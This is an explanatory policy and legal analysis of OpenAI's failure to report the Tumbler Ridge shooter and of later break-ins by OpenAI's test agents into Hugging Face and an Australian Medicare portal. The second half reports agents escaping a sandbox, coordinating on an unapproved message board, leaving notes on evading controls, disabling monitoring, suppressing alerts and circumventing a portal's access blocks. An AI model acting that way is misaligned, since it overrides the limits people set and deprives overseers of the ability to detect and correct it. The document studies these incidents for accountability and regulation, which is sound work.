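Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa on 24 February. He and the other ministers present said they were disappointed that the company had brought no substantial new safety measures, and Sean Fraser, the justice minister, threatened legislation. In the letter of 26 February, OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan.

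Some of this has since happened. By September OpenAI was in direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre and had reviewed past cases. Solomon's office said it would be premature to call these steps sufficient, and the federal Canadian AI Safety Institute was still reviewing the company's practices. Sam Altman had apologised to the people of Tumbler Ridge in April for OpenAI's failure to alert the police.

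In July Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, announced that the province had hired lawyers in Vancouver and California to prepare a case against OpenAI and its decision-makers. The province wanted money for the town's recovery, including a new school, according to Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI over*. It has since filed the lawsuit, and victims' families are suing OpenAI separately in California. Sharma's party then lost the provincial election. On 19 November she asked the incoming premier, Lorne Doerkson, a Conservative, to confirm that his government would continue the case.

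Sharma had also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make it easier to hold people and companies accountable for what an AI system does, which is harder when an AI agent commits the act itself. Fraser's office answered that criminal law already applies equally to technology companies. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, agrees that the Code needs no change. He argues in CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) that existing offences, together with the duties in federal Bill C-34, would give police and prosecutors adequate tools. The RCMP has not ruled out charges, although it is unclear whom it could charge.

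#### OpenAI and the privacy commissioner

British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for its policies and for details of its products' interactions with Van Rootselaar, but the company did not comply. In June the commissioner opened an investigation into how ChatGPT used personal information, including whether its responses could influence a user's behaviour. In September the commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce the requested information. By 30 October OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order (CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)).

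OpenAI will struggle if it argues that a Californian company is outside the commissioner's authority. In February 2026, British Columbia's Court of Appeal upheld an order by the same office against Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company. Hung (2026) explains in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information And Privacy Commissioner)* that the judges found Clearview's online activities had a real and substantial connection to the province. ChatGPT has paying users there, so OpenAI's connection is at least as strong. OpenAI may have a better argument about the scope of the request, since the commissioner wants records that also matter in the lawsuits.

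### Permission to report and duties to report

Canada's private-sector privacy law allows a company to disclose personal information to the authorities if it believes that there is a risk of significant harm or that somebody will break the law. OpenAI could therefore have called the RCMP in June 2025 even if the case did not meet its own stricter test. America's Stored Communications Act generally stops communications providers from handing over their customers' messages, but it too allows disclosure in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. That exception may help explain why American companies think in terms of imminent danger. But the judge who released the logs found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

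Therapists in California have had a duty to protect since 1976, when the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. In that case, a student, Prosenjit Poddar, had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

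This duty is a poor fit for a chatbot company. A therapist has met the patient, has professional training and usually knows who is in danger. An OpenAI reviewer sees only text from a stranger, who may be planning a murder or writing a novel. The case also shows the risk of relying on referrals, because the psychologist did tell the police and they misjudged the danger.

The laws on child sexual abuse images are a closer precedent for internet companies. Canada and the United States both require service providers to report such material when they become aware of it, but neither requires them to search for it. The duty works fairly well because the images are illegal and software can recognise copies of known ones. A violent message is usually legal, and somebody has to work out what its author intends.

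Vincent Paquin, a psychiatrist at McGill University, has suggested California's SB 53 as a model for Canada. The law would not have helped in Tumbler Ridge, because the attack was too small to count as a catastrophe under it and because it requires companies to report incidents, not suspicious users.

### Bill C-34

The federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It would bar children under 16 from having social media accounts and create a Digital Safety Commission. It would also place safety duties on companies that run chatbots, for the first time in Canada, but would not require them to report anyone to the police.

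According to Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation to make social media services and AI* (2026), a chatbot company would instead have to be open about its reporting thresholds for crises, such as when a user intends to harm somebody. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), if a user expresses an intent to kill or seriously injure another person, the service would also have to interrupt the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. The company would also have to reduce the risk that its chatbot encourages violence. The commission could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

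If the bill had been law in 2025, ChatGPT might have had to refer Van Rootselaar to a counsellor. But she could have closed the chat window, and the bill would not have required anyone to tell the police. If she had presented her plans as fiction, she might not have triggered the crisis rule. The duty not to encourage violence looks more useful in this case, because it applies to ChatGPT's replies whether or not the user admits to a plan.

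It is not entirely clear which chatbots the bill covers. Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* concludes that ChatGPT and Claude meet four of the five parts of the definition. The fifth is that people could use the system to simulate a lasting human-like relationship. Most general chatbots would probably qualify, since the bill considers only what a system is capable of.

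The bill passed its second reading on 29 October, according to Rebel News' *Liberal online safety bill puts new regulator at centre of free speech*, and went to the House of Commons heritage committee. On 1 December the responsible minister, Marc Miller, told reporters that he was open to reasonable amendments (HeadTopics' *Miller Open to Amending Digital Safety Bill C-34 Amid Censorship Concerns*). The committee must still finish its work, and the bill must then pass its remaining stages in the House and the Senate. Even then, the government would have to write many of the details into regulations, which DLA Piper expects to take years.

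### How many referrals would be right?

Very few people who write about violence go on to commit it, so even a careful reviewer will refer many harmless users. The following example uses only invented numbers to illustrate the size of the problem.

Suppose 10 million people in Canada use a chatbot in a year, and 20 of them intend to kill or seriously injure somebody. An automated filter flags 19 of the 20, along with one in every 1,000 harmless users, or about 10,000 people. Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations and judge 16 of the 19 dangerous users to be credible threats, but also one in ten of the flagged harmless users, or about 1,000 people. If the reviewers also require the threat to be imminent, they refer only eight dangerous users and ten harmless ones to the police.

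| What the company refers | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Total referrals | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every automated flag | 19 | 10,000 | 10,019 | 0.2% |
| Threats that reviewers find credible | 16 | 1,000 | 1,016 | 1.6% |
| Threats that are credible and imminent | 8 | 10 | 18 | 44% |

Under the strictest rule, nearly half the referrals are of dangerous users, but the company fails to refer 12 of the 20 dangerous users. Dropping the requirement of imminence adds eight of those 12, but also 990 harmless people, or about 124 for each additional dangerous user. Referring every flag adds only three more dangerous users, and 3,000 harmless people for each. These figures support Laidlaw's view that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable".

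Police could handle the referrals under the middle rule. If each referral took five hours and an officer worked 1,700 hours a year, 1,016 referrals would occupy three officers for a year. Referring every flag would require about 29 officers.

The result depends heavily on how rare dangerous users are. If only two of the 10 million were dangerous, reviewers applying the middle rule would find one or two of them and still refer about 1,000 harmless people. Nobody outside the companies can replace these invented rates with real ones. Brian McQuinn, a researcher at the University of Regina, has asked for data on how many people the companies have banned for threatening to harm themselves or others, and whether anybody followed up.

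### The case for a legal duty

A company that decides whether to call the police has a conflict of interest. A referral may frighten away other customers. It also gives investigators a record of what the company's product said, and if ChatGPT had encouraged the user, that record could become evidence against OpenAI. A legal duty to report would make it harder for such worries to influence the decision, and would support employees who want to report a user when their managers do not.

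The Tyee (2026), a news site in British Columbia, argues that the failure in this case was institutional. OpenAI's software flagged the account and human reviewers read the messages, but the company did not alert police because of thresholds it had set without outside approval. The Tyee also criticizes OpenAI's revised criteria because the company again wrote them itself.

Police can also combine a referral with facts that no developer has. The RCMP faces questions about its earlier contacts with Van Rootselaar's family over mental health and firearms, which a reviewer in California could not have known about. An officer who knows there are guns in the house may take a message more seriously than a reviewer who sees only the message and thinks it looks like fantasy. But a referral might not have prevented the attack, which happened even though police already knew something about the family.

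### Surveillance and wrongful investigation

Within weeks of the shooting, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, made the best-known argument against a duty to report. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) accepts that a referral would have been better in hindsight. But he argues that if companies had to report what users write in private, they would have to watch users more closely. The same standard would presumably apply to email, text messages and documents stored online, and so to almost everything people write. If the threshold were low, harmless users could face police investigations "or worse".

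Geist would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it. He thinks the real problem is that a minister had to summon executives to find out what the process was, and he proposes an AI Transparency Act in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 259* (Geist, 2026). His position is closer to his opponents' than his article's title suggests. He told BetaKit that if companies' standards fail to meet Canadians' needs, a law may have to set a national standard.

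The comparison with email is his weakest point, because an email provider only carries messages between people, while OpenAI's product writes one side of every conversation. OpenAI also already scans those conversations for signs of violence. A duty to report what its reviewers have already found would not create that surveillance, although it would make the consequences for users more serious.

The harm that reporting users to police can cause is a good reason for caution. Sharon Bauer, a privacy lawyer in Toronto, considers the word "imminent" important because a lower threshold could stigmatise people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI has warned that excessive enforcement can distress young people and their families. A police visit can go badly for somebody in a mental health crisis, and people who fear one may stop telling a chatbot, or anyone else, about violent thoughts they would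 never act on. A determined attacker can also avoid being reported by downloading an open model and running it where no company will see the conversation.

OpenAI's privacy record gives users another reason to worry. In May 2026 four Canadian privacy commissioners found that the company had broken federal and provincial law while developing early versions of ChatGPT. It had collected vast amounts of personal information, including details of people's health and political views, without valid consent (BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*). A reporting duty would also have to satisfy Canada's constitution. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that a law authorising a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. Courts might well strike down a duty to send every automated flag to the police.

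Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, doubts the police could use the information. Much of what people type into ChatGPT could suggest some kind of harm, and he says officers often lack the expertise to evaluate it. In the example, three officers could handle the middle rule only if they knew how to interpret such conversations and had specialists to consult.

### What a reasonable duty would look like

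If a company can be fined for failing to report a killer, but not for reporting a harmless novelist, it will report too many people. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association makes a similar objection to C-34, warning that platforms will suppress lawful speech to avoid fines. A duty to report only what a company knows has the opposite problem, because the company can avoid it by employing fewer reviewers. McQuinn says social media companies learned this after Elon Musk dismissed Twitter's safety teams: "If you don't know, then you can't be held responsible."

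A narrow duty still seems better than leaving the choice to each developer. When trained reviewers conclude from a conversation that the user credibly intends to kill or seriously injure somebody, the company should have to tell a specialist police unit, even if the attack does not seem imminent. It should not have to report every flagged conversation or face a penalty for an honest mistake. The unit could first check its own records and visit the user only if it found something else to worry about. It should delete the referral once it had ruled out a threat, because most people reported under this rule would be harmless.

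To stop companies from monitoring users less, Parliament could use the audits and public safety plans that C-34 already requires. A company could publish how many users its software flagged, how many its reviewers referred and how many of those the police considered dangerous. The police would have to supply the last figure, which the bill does not yet require.

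## Investigations after AI agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal

During internal tests in June and July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into an Australian government health statistics portal and then into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. No customer was involved, unlike in the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI had to decide whether to report one to the police. Investigators in both countries had to rely on records held mostly by OpenAI and on laws that legislators had written for human intruders.

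### The July attack and the warnings before it

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents ran on two of its most advanced models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one not yet released, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Most of the known timeline comes from *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters investigation, based largely on unnamed sources, that The Straits Times published. An agent tried to break out around 9 July. The Hugging Face intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and on 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had hacked it.

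OpenAI's staff found clues in their own logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. OpenAI and Hugging Face first discussed the attack on about 20 July, after Hugging Face had called the FBI. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. It later said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but did not identify any.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives a slightly different account. It says OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. The two accounts are consistent if OpenAI meant Hugging Face's public announcement. In both, Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did.

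METR, the non-profit that investigated the attack, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that Hugging Face found the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had gained access to five customer datasets.

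OpenAI had missed earlier warning signs. Before the July attack, one agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal controls. In some earlier tests, somebody or something had disconnected the monitoring systems. Reuters could not establish whether either event was linked to the attack.

Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, later found a clearer warning. OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to probe the site as early as 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that two outside experts agreed the agents were responsible, and that nobody found evidence of a breach in May. OpenAI had described part of this activity, the theft of one user's credential, in its August report on the attack. It has accepted that, with hindsight,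 "some early signals" should have made it respond sooner.

### The American inquiries

By early December, at least six American authorities had begun looking into the attack or the wider pattern of incidents, not counting the FBI, which declined to say whether it was investigating.

| Inquiry | Legal power | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 state attorneys general | State consumer protection and privacy laws, but their joint letter compels nothing | OpenAI is on notice to keep its records |
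| Alabama attorney general | Subpoenas and civil suits under consumer law | Subpoena issued in August |
| Senator Josh Hawley's subcommittee | Hearings, and subpoenas if the committee's rules allow | Republicans lose control of the Senate in January 2027 |
| Federal Trade Commission | Compulsory demands, and civil suits over unfair or deceptive practices | Demands sent on 14 October |
| Delaware Department of Justice | Subpoenas | Subpoena served by 2 November |
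| California attorney general | Subpoenas and civil suits under state law | Lawsuit filed on 16 November, no ruling yet |

State attorneys general were the first to act. On 4 August, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had told OpenAI to preserve every record of the breach, including the notes its agent had left. They also told the company to protect employees who report dangerous conduct and to stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

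A letter like this gives a company reason to expect a lawsuit, so a judge can later penalise the company if it destroys evidence. A developer may otherwise have little reason to store the enormous logs of old test runs. The letter can't force the company to hand over a document or stop a test.

Alabama then opened its own investigation. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests, including for technical records, the names of everybody involved in the test, and the names of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of any model testing. If OpenAI no longer has a relevant document, it must say who destroyed it, when and why. The state is relying on its consumer protection law. Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the attorney general's office as asking whether OpenAI's "inability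 or unwillingness" to make its products safe broke that law. The law is a slightly awkward fit, since nobody in Alabama had bought the agents as products.

#### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, began his investigation with a letter to Sam Altman dated 9 September. Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that he asked 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October for answers. He accused OpenAI of redacting important details from its report and of recklessly continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour.

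A congressional committee can subpoena witnesses, embarrass a company in public and write legislation, but it can't fine anyone or bring charges. Hawley will lose his chair when the Democrats take over the Senate in January. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that Maggie Hassan, the Democrat who will chair the parent committee, has promised an early hearing on the risks AI poses to homeland security and critical infrastructure. Senators will therefore probably keep examining these risks after the change of party, though they may not pursue Hawley's questions.

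The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has the widest inquiry, covering the industry rather than one company. The inquiry began over the summer, and on 14 October the agency sent subpoenas for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency also plans to question senior executives under oath. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* adds that other organisations will receive subpoenas later.

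The FTC can sue a company that misleads the public or treats it unfairly, and has often done so after firms failed to protect customers' data. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Instead, it gets an order requiring the company to change its practices, and can seek fines if the company breaks the order. Years of supervision under such an order might well burden a developer more than a fine would.

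#### California goes to court

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of the month, and sued on 16 November. When announcing the subpoena, he said developers have a legal responsibility to stop their models from carrying out cyberattacks, including during testing (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

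He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. He also argues that the company's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. Neither claim relies on a law written specifically for AI. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

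The lawsuit mentions many incidents besides the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are the company's own reports of lost control, and that nobody has independently confirmed 80 cyberattacks.

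OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. Its spokesman also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The other developers' incidents do not excuse OpenAI's, but they are a reason to prefer an industry-wide inquiry like the FTC's to a lawsuit against one firm. OpenAI could also reasonably complain that Bonta is using its own admissions against it, which may lead competitors to admit less.

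Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's Department of Justice served its subpoena a year after approving OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure.

### The Australian portal

The break-in at the Australian portal was earlier and smaller, but OpenAI took much longer to report it. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent first failed to get non-public data from one government institute. On 18 June it tried a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way in and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

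OpenAI staff discovered the breach in August, while reviewing billions of past agent runs for misbehaviour. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* gives the date as 11 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address where the public can report security flaws.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, reports that the agency's security team found OpenAI's email almost 36 hours after it arrived and took until 15 September to confirm that the flaw was real. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

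Albanese complained to Altman that OpenAI had taken far too long, and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). His government set up a taskforce to review how it handles AI incidents and began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency.

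Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, he also called the agent's visits to three other government websites "entirely normal". Documents the government released two months later show that the agent had tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which makes his description of that visit hard to accept.

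Parliament took up the matter at a hearing on 6 October, and on 23 November the government tabled the emails and texts at Senator Fatima Payman's request. The government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. Albanese had warned of legal consequences for OpenAI, but no prosecutor in Australia or the United States seems to have charged anybody over either break-in.

### Notification in the two cases

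The following comparison uses Australian time for the Medicare portal break-in, which happened early on 19 June. Reports of an 84-day delay count from the American date of the break-in to an Australian end date, which adds a day.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in begins | 11 July | 19 June |
| Victim detects it | By 16 July | Not before OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI discovers that its agents did it | About 18–19 July | By 12 August |
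| OpenAI contacts the victim | About 20 July | 10 September |
| From break-in to OpenAI's discovery | About a week | 54 days |
| From discovery to notice | One or two days | 29 days |
| Total delay | About 9 days | 83 days |

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face quickly once it knew, but it had little choice by then. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and called the FBI, and might soon have identified the attacker on its own. Nobody else knew about the Australian break-in, and OpenAI waited four weeks to report it. It may have spent some of that time checking its findings, since it was searching an enormous number of old runs. But it could have sent the agency a short warning at once, so that the agency could fix the flaw, and provided the details later.

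A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay in Australia. If a law had required OpenAI to notify the victim within 72 hours of discovery, the period New York and Illinois have chosen for reports to state authorities, Services Australia would have heard by about 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. The 54 days before discovery would not have changed. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents, unless the law requires them to monitor their agents and review their logs.

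Sending the email to a public mailbox was also a problem. That is reasonable for a bank reporting a flaw in a government website, but a company whose own agent has broken into a government system should telephone the national cybersecurity centre, which can tell ministers and check other agencies the same day. OpenAI had made a similar mistake after Tumbler Ridge, when it had to ask the province how to contact the police. A public list of emergency contacts for developers would be an easy improvement, but governments also have to make sure that somebody reads the messages.

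Australia's existing data breach law would not have helped much. It requires the organisation that holds people's personal information to report a breach, but here the intruder was the one with something to report, and no personal information seems to have been involved.

### Who held the evidence, and who could read it

An investigator needs three sets of records to reconstruct either break-in. Records from the victim's computers show what reached them and what left. The developer's logs show what task the agent had, what it wrote while working on it and which tools it used. Only the developer's emails and meeting notes can show what employees knew and when they knew it, which is the main question for a court.

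OpenAI held the last two sets, so every investigator needed the company to cooperate or had to compel it legally. Services Australia had to rely on OpenAI's offer of a briefing and supporting evidence. California served a subpoena but got little in return. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, citing the complaint, reports that OpenAI supplied public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen" communications with outsiders. This limited response may partly explain why Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena. In a lawsuit, his lawyers can question OpenAI employees under oath and ask a judge to order the company to produce documents.

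The records are also hard to read. A detective who spent one minute on each of the 70,000 messages and files that METR counted would need about 29 weeks of full-time reading, not including anything the agents did outside the message board. Investigators therefore need software, and probably AI models, to sort the logs, as well as people who know how agents behave in tests. METR had such people and could describe how the agents had organised themselves, which a police force would have struggled to do.

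But METR investigated OpenAI by agreement with the company and could not compel anyone to answer. Hawley complained that OpenAI had given METR too little information. He wrote in a letter quoted in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) that the reviewers had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed it. METR's findings are good evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI's managers knew beforehand.

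The logs may be incomplete, so an investigator who finds no record of a break-in can't be certain that there was none. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using inside the company had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring. Bonta cites this disclosure in his lawsuit.

Outsiders with no official role made some of the most useful discoveries. Besides Wiedermann-Moeller's work on the May activity, the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found an incident at RubyGems, a public library of software. According to two people who spoke to Reuters, OpenAI's employees learned that the company's AI was responsible only when the group told them. These researchers worked from traces the agents had left outside OpenAI, so their findings did not depend on the company's honesty. But volunteers will find such traces only where they happen to look. Official investigators could search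 for them systematically if they hired people with these skills.

### Did anybody commit a crime?

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. 1030. A person commits its most general offence by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond what they were allowed, and obtaining information by doing so. The law covers practically any computer connected to the internet, including many abroad, so the Australian portal could qualify.

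| Element | A criminal orders an agent to break in | An agent breaks in although nobody told it to | A developer ignored warnings about its agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person or company that the law can punish | Yes | No, the agent is software | Yes |
| Access without authorisation | Yes, through the agent | Yes | Yes, through the agent |
| Intent to gain that access | Yes | No human had it | Probably not, unless somebody knew or chose not to know |
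| Information obtained | Yes | Yes | Yes |

#### An agent that nobody told to break in

The Australian case is the simplest. An OpenAI employee asked for research on medical spending, and the agent broke into the portal without being asked to. The portal had refused its requests and it found a way around the refusal, which would look deliberate if a human had done it. But a court can't convict software, and the employee didn't intend to hack anything.

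In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's testers wanted their agents to hack practice targets inside the test, but as far as anyone has shown, they intended no intrusion outside it. That difference matters because of a federal appeals court's 1991 ruling in the case of Robert Morris. In 1988 Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and crashed many of them. He had not meant to cause damage, but the court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no permission to use. Under that ruling, someone who launches an autonomous program is responsible if they intended the intrusion, even if it goes further than they expected.

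#### A developer that ignored warnings

A company can commit this crime through its employees, but a prosecutor normally has to find an employee with the necessary intent. The warnings at OpenAI would help to prove carelessness. If a manager knew about the May probing, the agent's notes and the disconnected monitoring, and approved another hacking test without repairing the barrier, a jury might call that reckless. But recklessness is not enough for this offence, which requires intentional access. Another part of the law punishes people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they first accessed the computer intentionally.

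Prosecutors have one way around this. American courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Suppose an engineer had seen traffic from the test to Hugging Face on 11 July, guessed what it was, and switched off the alerts so that the test could finish. A prosecutor could argue that the engineer knew about the intrusion and chose to let it continue. Reuters' sources, however, said that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, which produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. Missing an attack because of overwork is not a crime under this statute.

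Unlike American prosecutors, Australian prosecutors can use the federal Criminal Code to establish that a company had the intent or recklessness an offence requires by proving that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the breach. Bonta blames the attack on a culture at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety, and an Australian prosecutor could use evidence of such a culture. The prosecutor would still have to show that an employee or representative of the company carried out the forbidden act, and probably no Australian court has decided whether an AI agent's act counts as its developer's.

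### Section 4 of the executive order

About two weeks before the Medicare break-in, President Trump had told prosecutors to pursue AI-assisted hacking. Section 4 of his June order, published by the White House, directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against "anyone who utilizes AI" to illegally break into or damage a computer, or to commit another crime during such a break-in. It expressly includes people who use AI agents to unlawfully take data that is then used for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

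This wording fits a gang that sends an agent to steal a hospital's records, but not OpenAI's tests. Every case described in Section 4 requires somebody to use AI to do something already illegal. Nobody set out to use an agent to break into Hugging Face or the Medicare portal illegally, and there is no sign that anybody later used the data for a crime.

Trump could not have filled this gap by executive order, because only Congress can create a federal crime. But he could have told the Justice Department to study the problem, or told federal investigators to train specialists in agents' logs. Section 4 does neither. It also doesn't cover notifying victims, preserving logs or what a developer should do when it loses control of a model. These omissions are easier to understand because Trump signed the order before either break-in happened, though the White House has had less excuse for them since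 July.

### Civil liability

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence in a civil court, it would not have to prove a guilty mind, only that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused Hugging Face harm. The missed warnings would be strong evidence that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. Showing harm might be more difficult, because American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating an attack, when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged.

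The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets victims sue, usually if they lost at least $5,000. They must prove a violation of the act, including intent, and the act bars claims for negligent software design. So Hugging Face could sue a human hacker, but OpenAI would have a good defence.

Hugging Face may not want to sue. It worked with OpenAI on the response to the attack, and its new owner, Nvidia, sells the chips that developers like OpenAI need. Australia's loss was probably too small to justify a lawsuit in a foreign court. One reason to let a public authority sue is that it can act when the victims prefer not to.

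Bonta's public nuisance claim is the more ambitious half of his case. States have used this doctrine against makers of opioids and lead paint, with mixed results, and judges may hesitate to extend it to software tests. He argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI can answer that it tests models to find out whether they are dangerous, and that the public would be worse off if it stopped. But that would not justify testing behind a barrier that agents had already got through.

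California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If the court counted 80 incidents and found both defendants liable, they would owe $400,000 together, a trivial amount for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted each misleading statement to a consumer instead, which could produce a far larger sum. An order changing how OpenAI tests its models would matter more than $400,000, because it could prevent another attack.

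Private groups have asked for even more. According to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days before Bonta did, asking the court to halt further AI development. A judge is much less likely to grant that than to order one company to repair its test environment.

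### Proposed fixes

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has suggested that developers should be liable for any harm when agents they instruct in a cybersecurity test carry out a real hack. Courts already apply this rule to some dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives, where a company usually has to pay for the damage even if it was careful. The comparison is fair because a developer that removes a model's safeguards and tells it to attack has chosen the risk, while the victim may not know about the test.

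The main objection is that strict liability could discourage useful tests, especially by organisations with less money than OpenAI. UK AISI also lost control of agents in July, and METR could hardly afford a large claim. Insurance or a cap for non-profit testers could address this. Ferguson's rule as he described it would not cover the Australian break-in, because that agent was doing research rather than taking a cybersecurity test. A better rule would make a developer pay whenever an agent it is testing breaks into someone else's system, whatever the task.

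Congress could go further and create a crime of recklessly letting an agent break into a computer. Environmental law provides a precedent, since a company can commit a federal crime by negligently polluting a river. The threat of prosecution would get executives' attention more reliably than a fine. But it would also give employees a reason to stay silent after an accident, when investigators most need them to talk. Congress should probably start with civil liability and a duty to report, and reserve criminal penalties for companies that hide an incident or destroy the logs.

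The most developed federal bill on incident reporting is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The bill would require developers of frontier models to report safety incidents, plan for severe risks and accept reviews by independent organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan has since been rewriting the bill to expand incident reporting and may go ahead without Obernolte. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for national rules that include incident reporting.

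Even a complete report to a federal office in Washington on 12 August would not necessarily have helped Services Australia, because the office could have filed it without passing it on, leaving the flaw in the Medicare portal open. Congress should therefore also require developers to notify the owner of the affected system directly, wherever it is, within a few days of discovering a break-in. Developers would also have to keep their agents' logs long enough, perhaps two years, for investigators to check what they reported.

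In November, House members from both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help Congress respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Lau and colleagues report that it will use its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence to find out what caused an incident. This may give a committee early information, but a caucus can't compel a developer to give access to its logs, and its industry contacts may work for the company under investigation.

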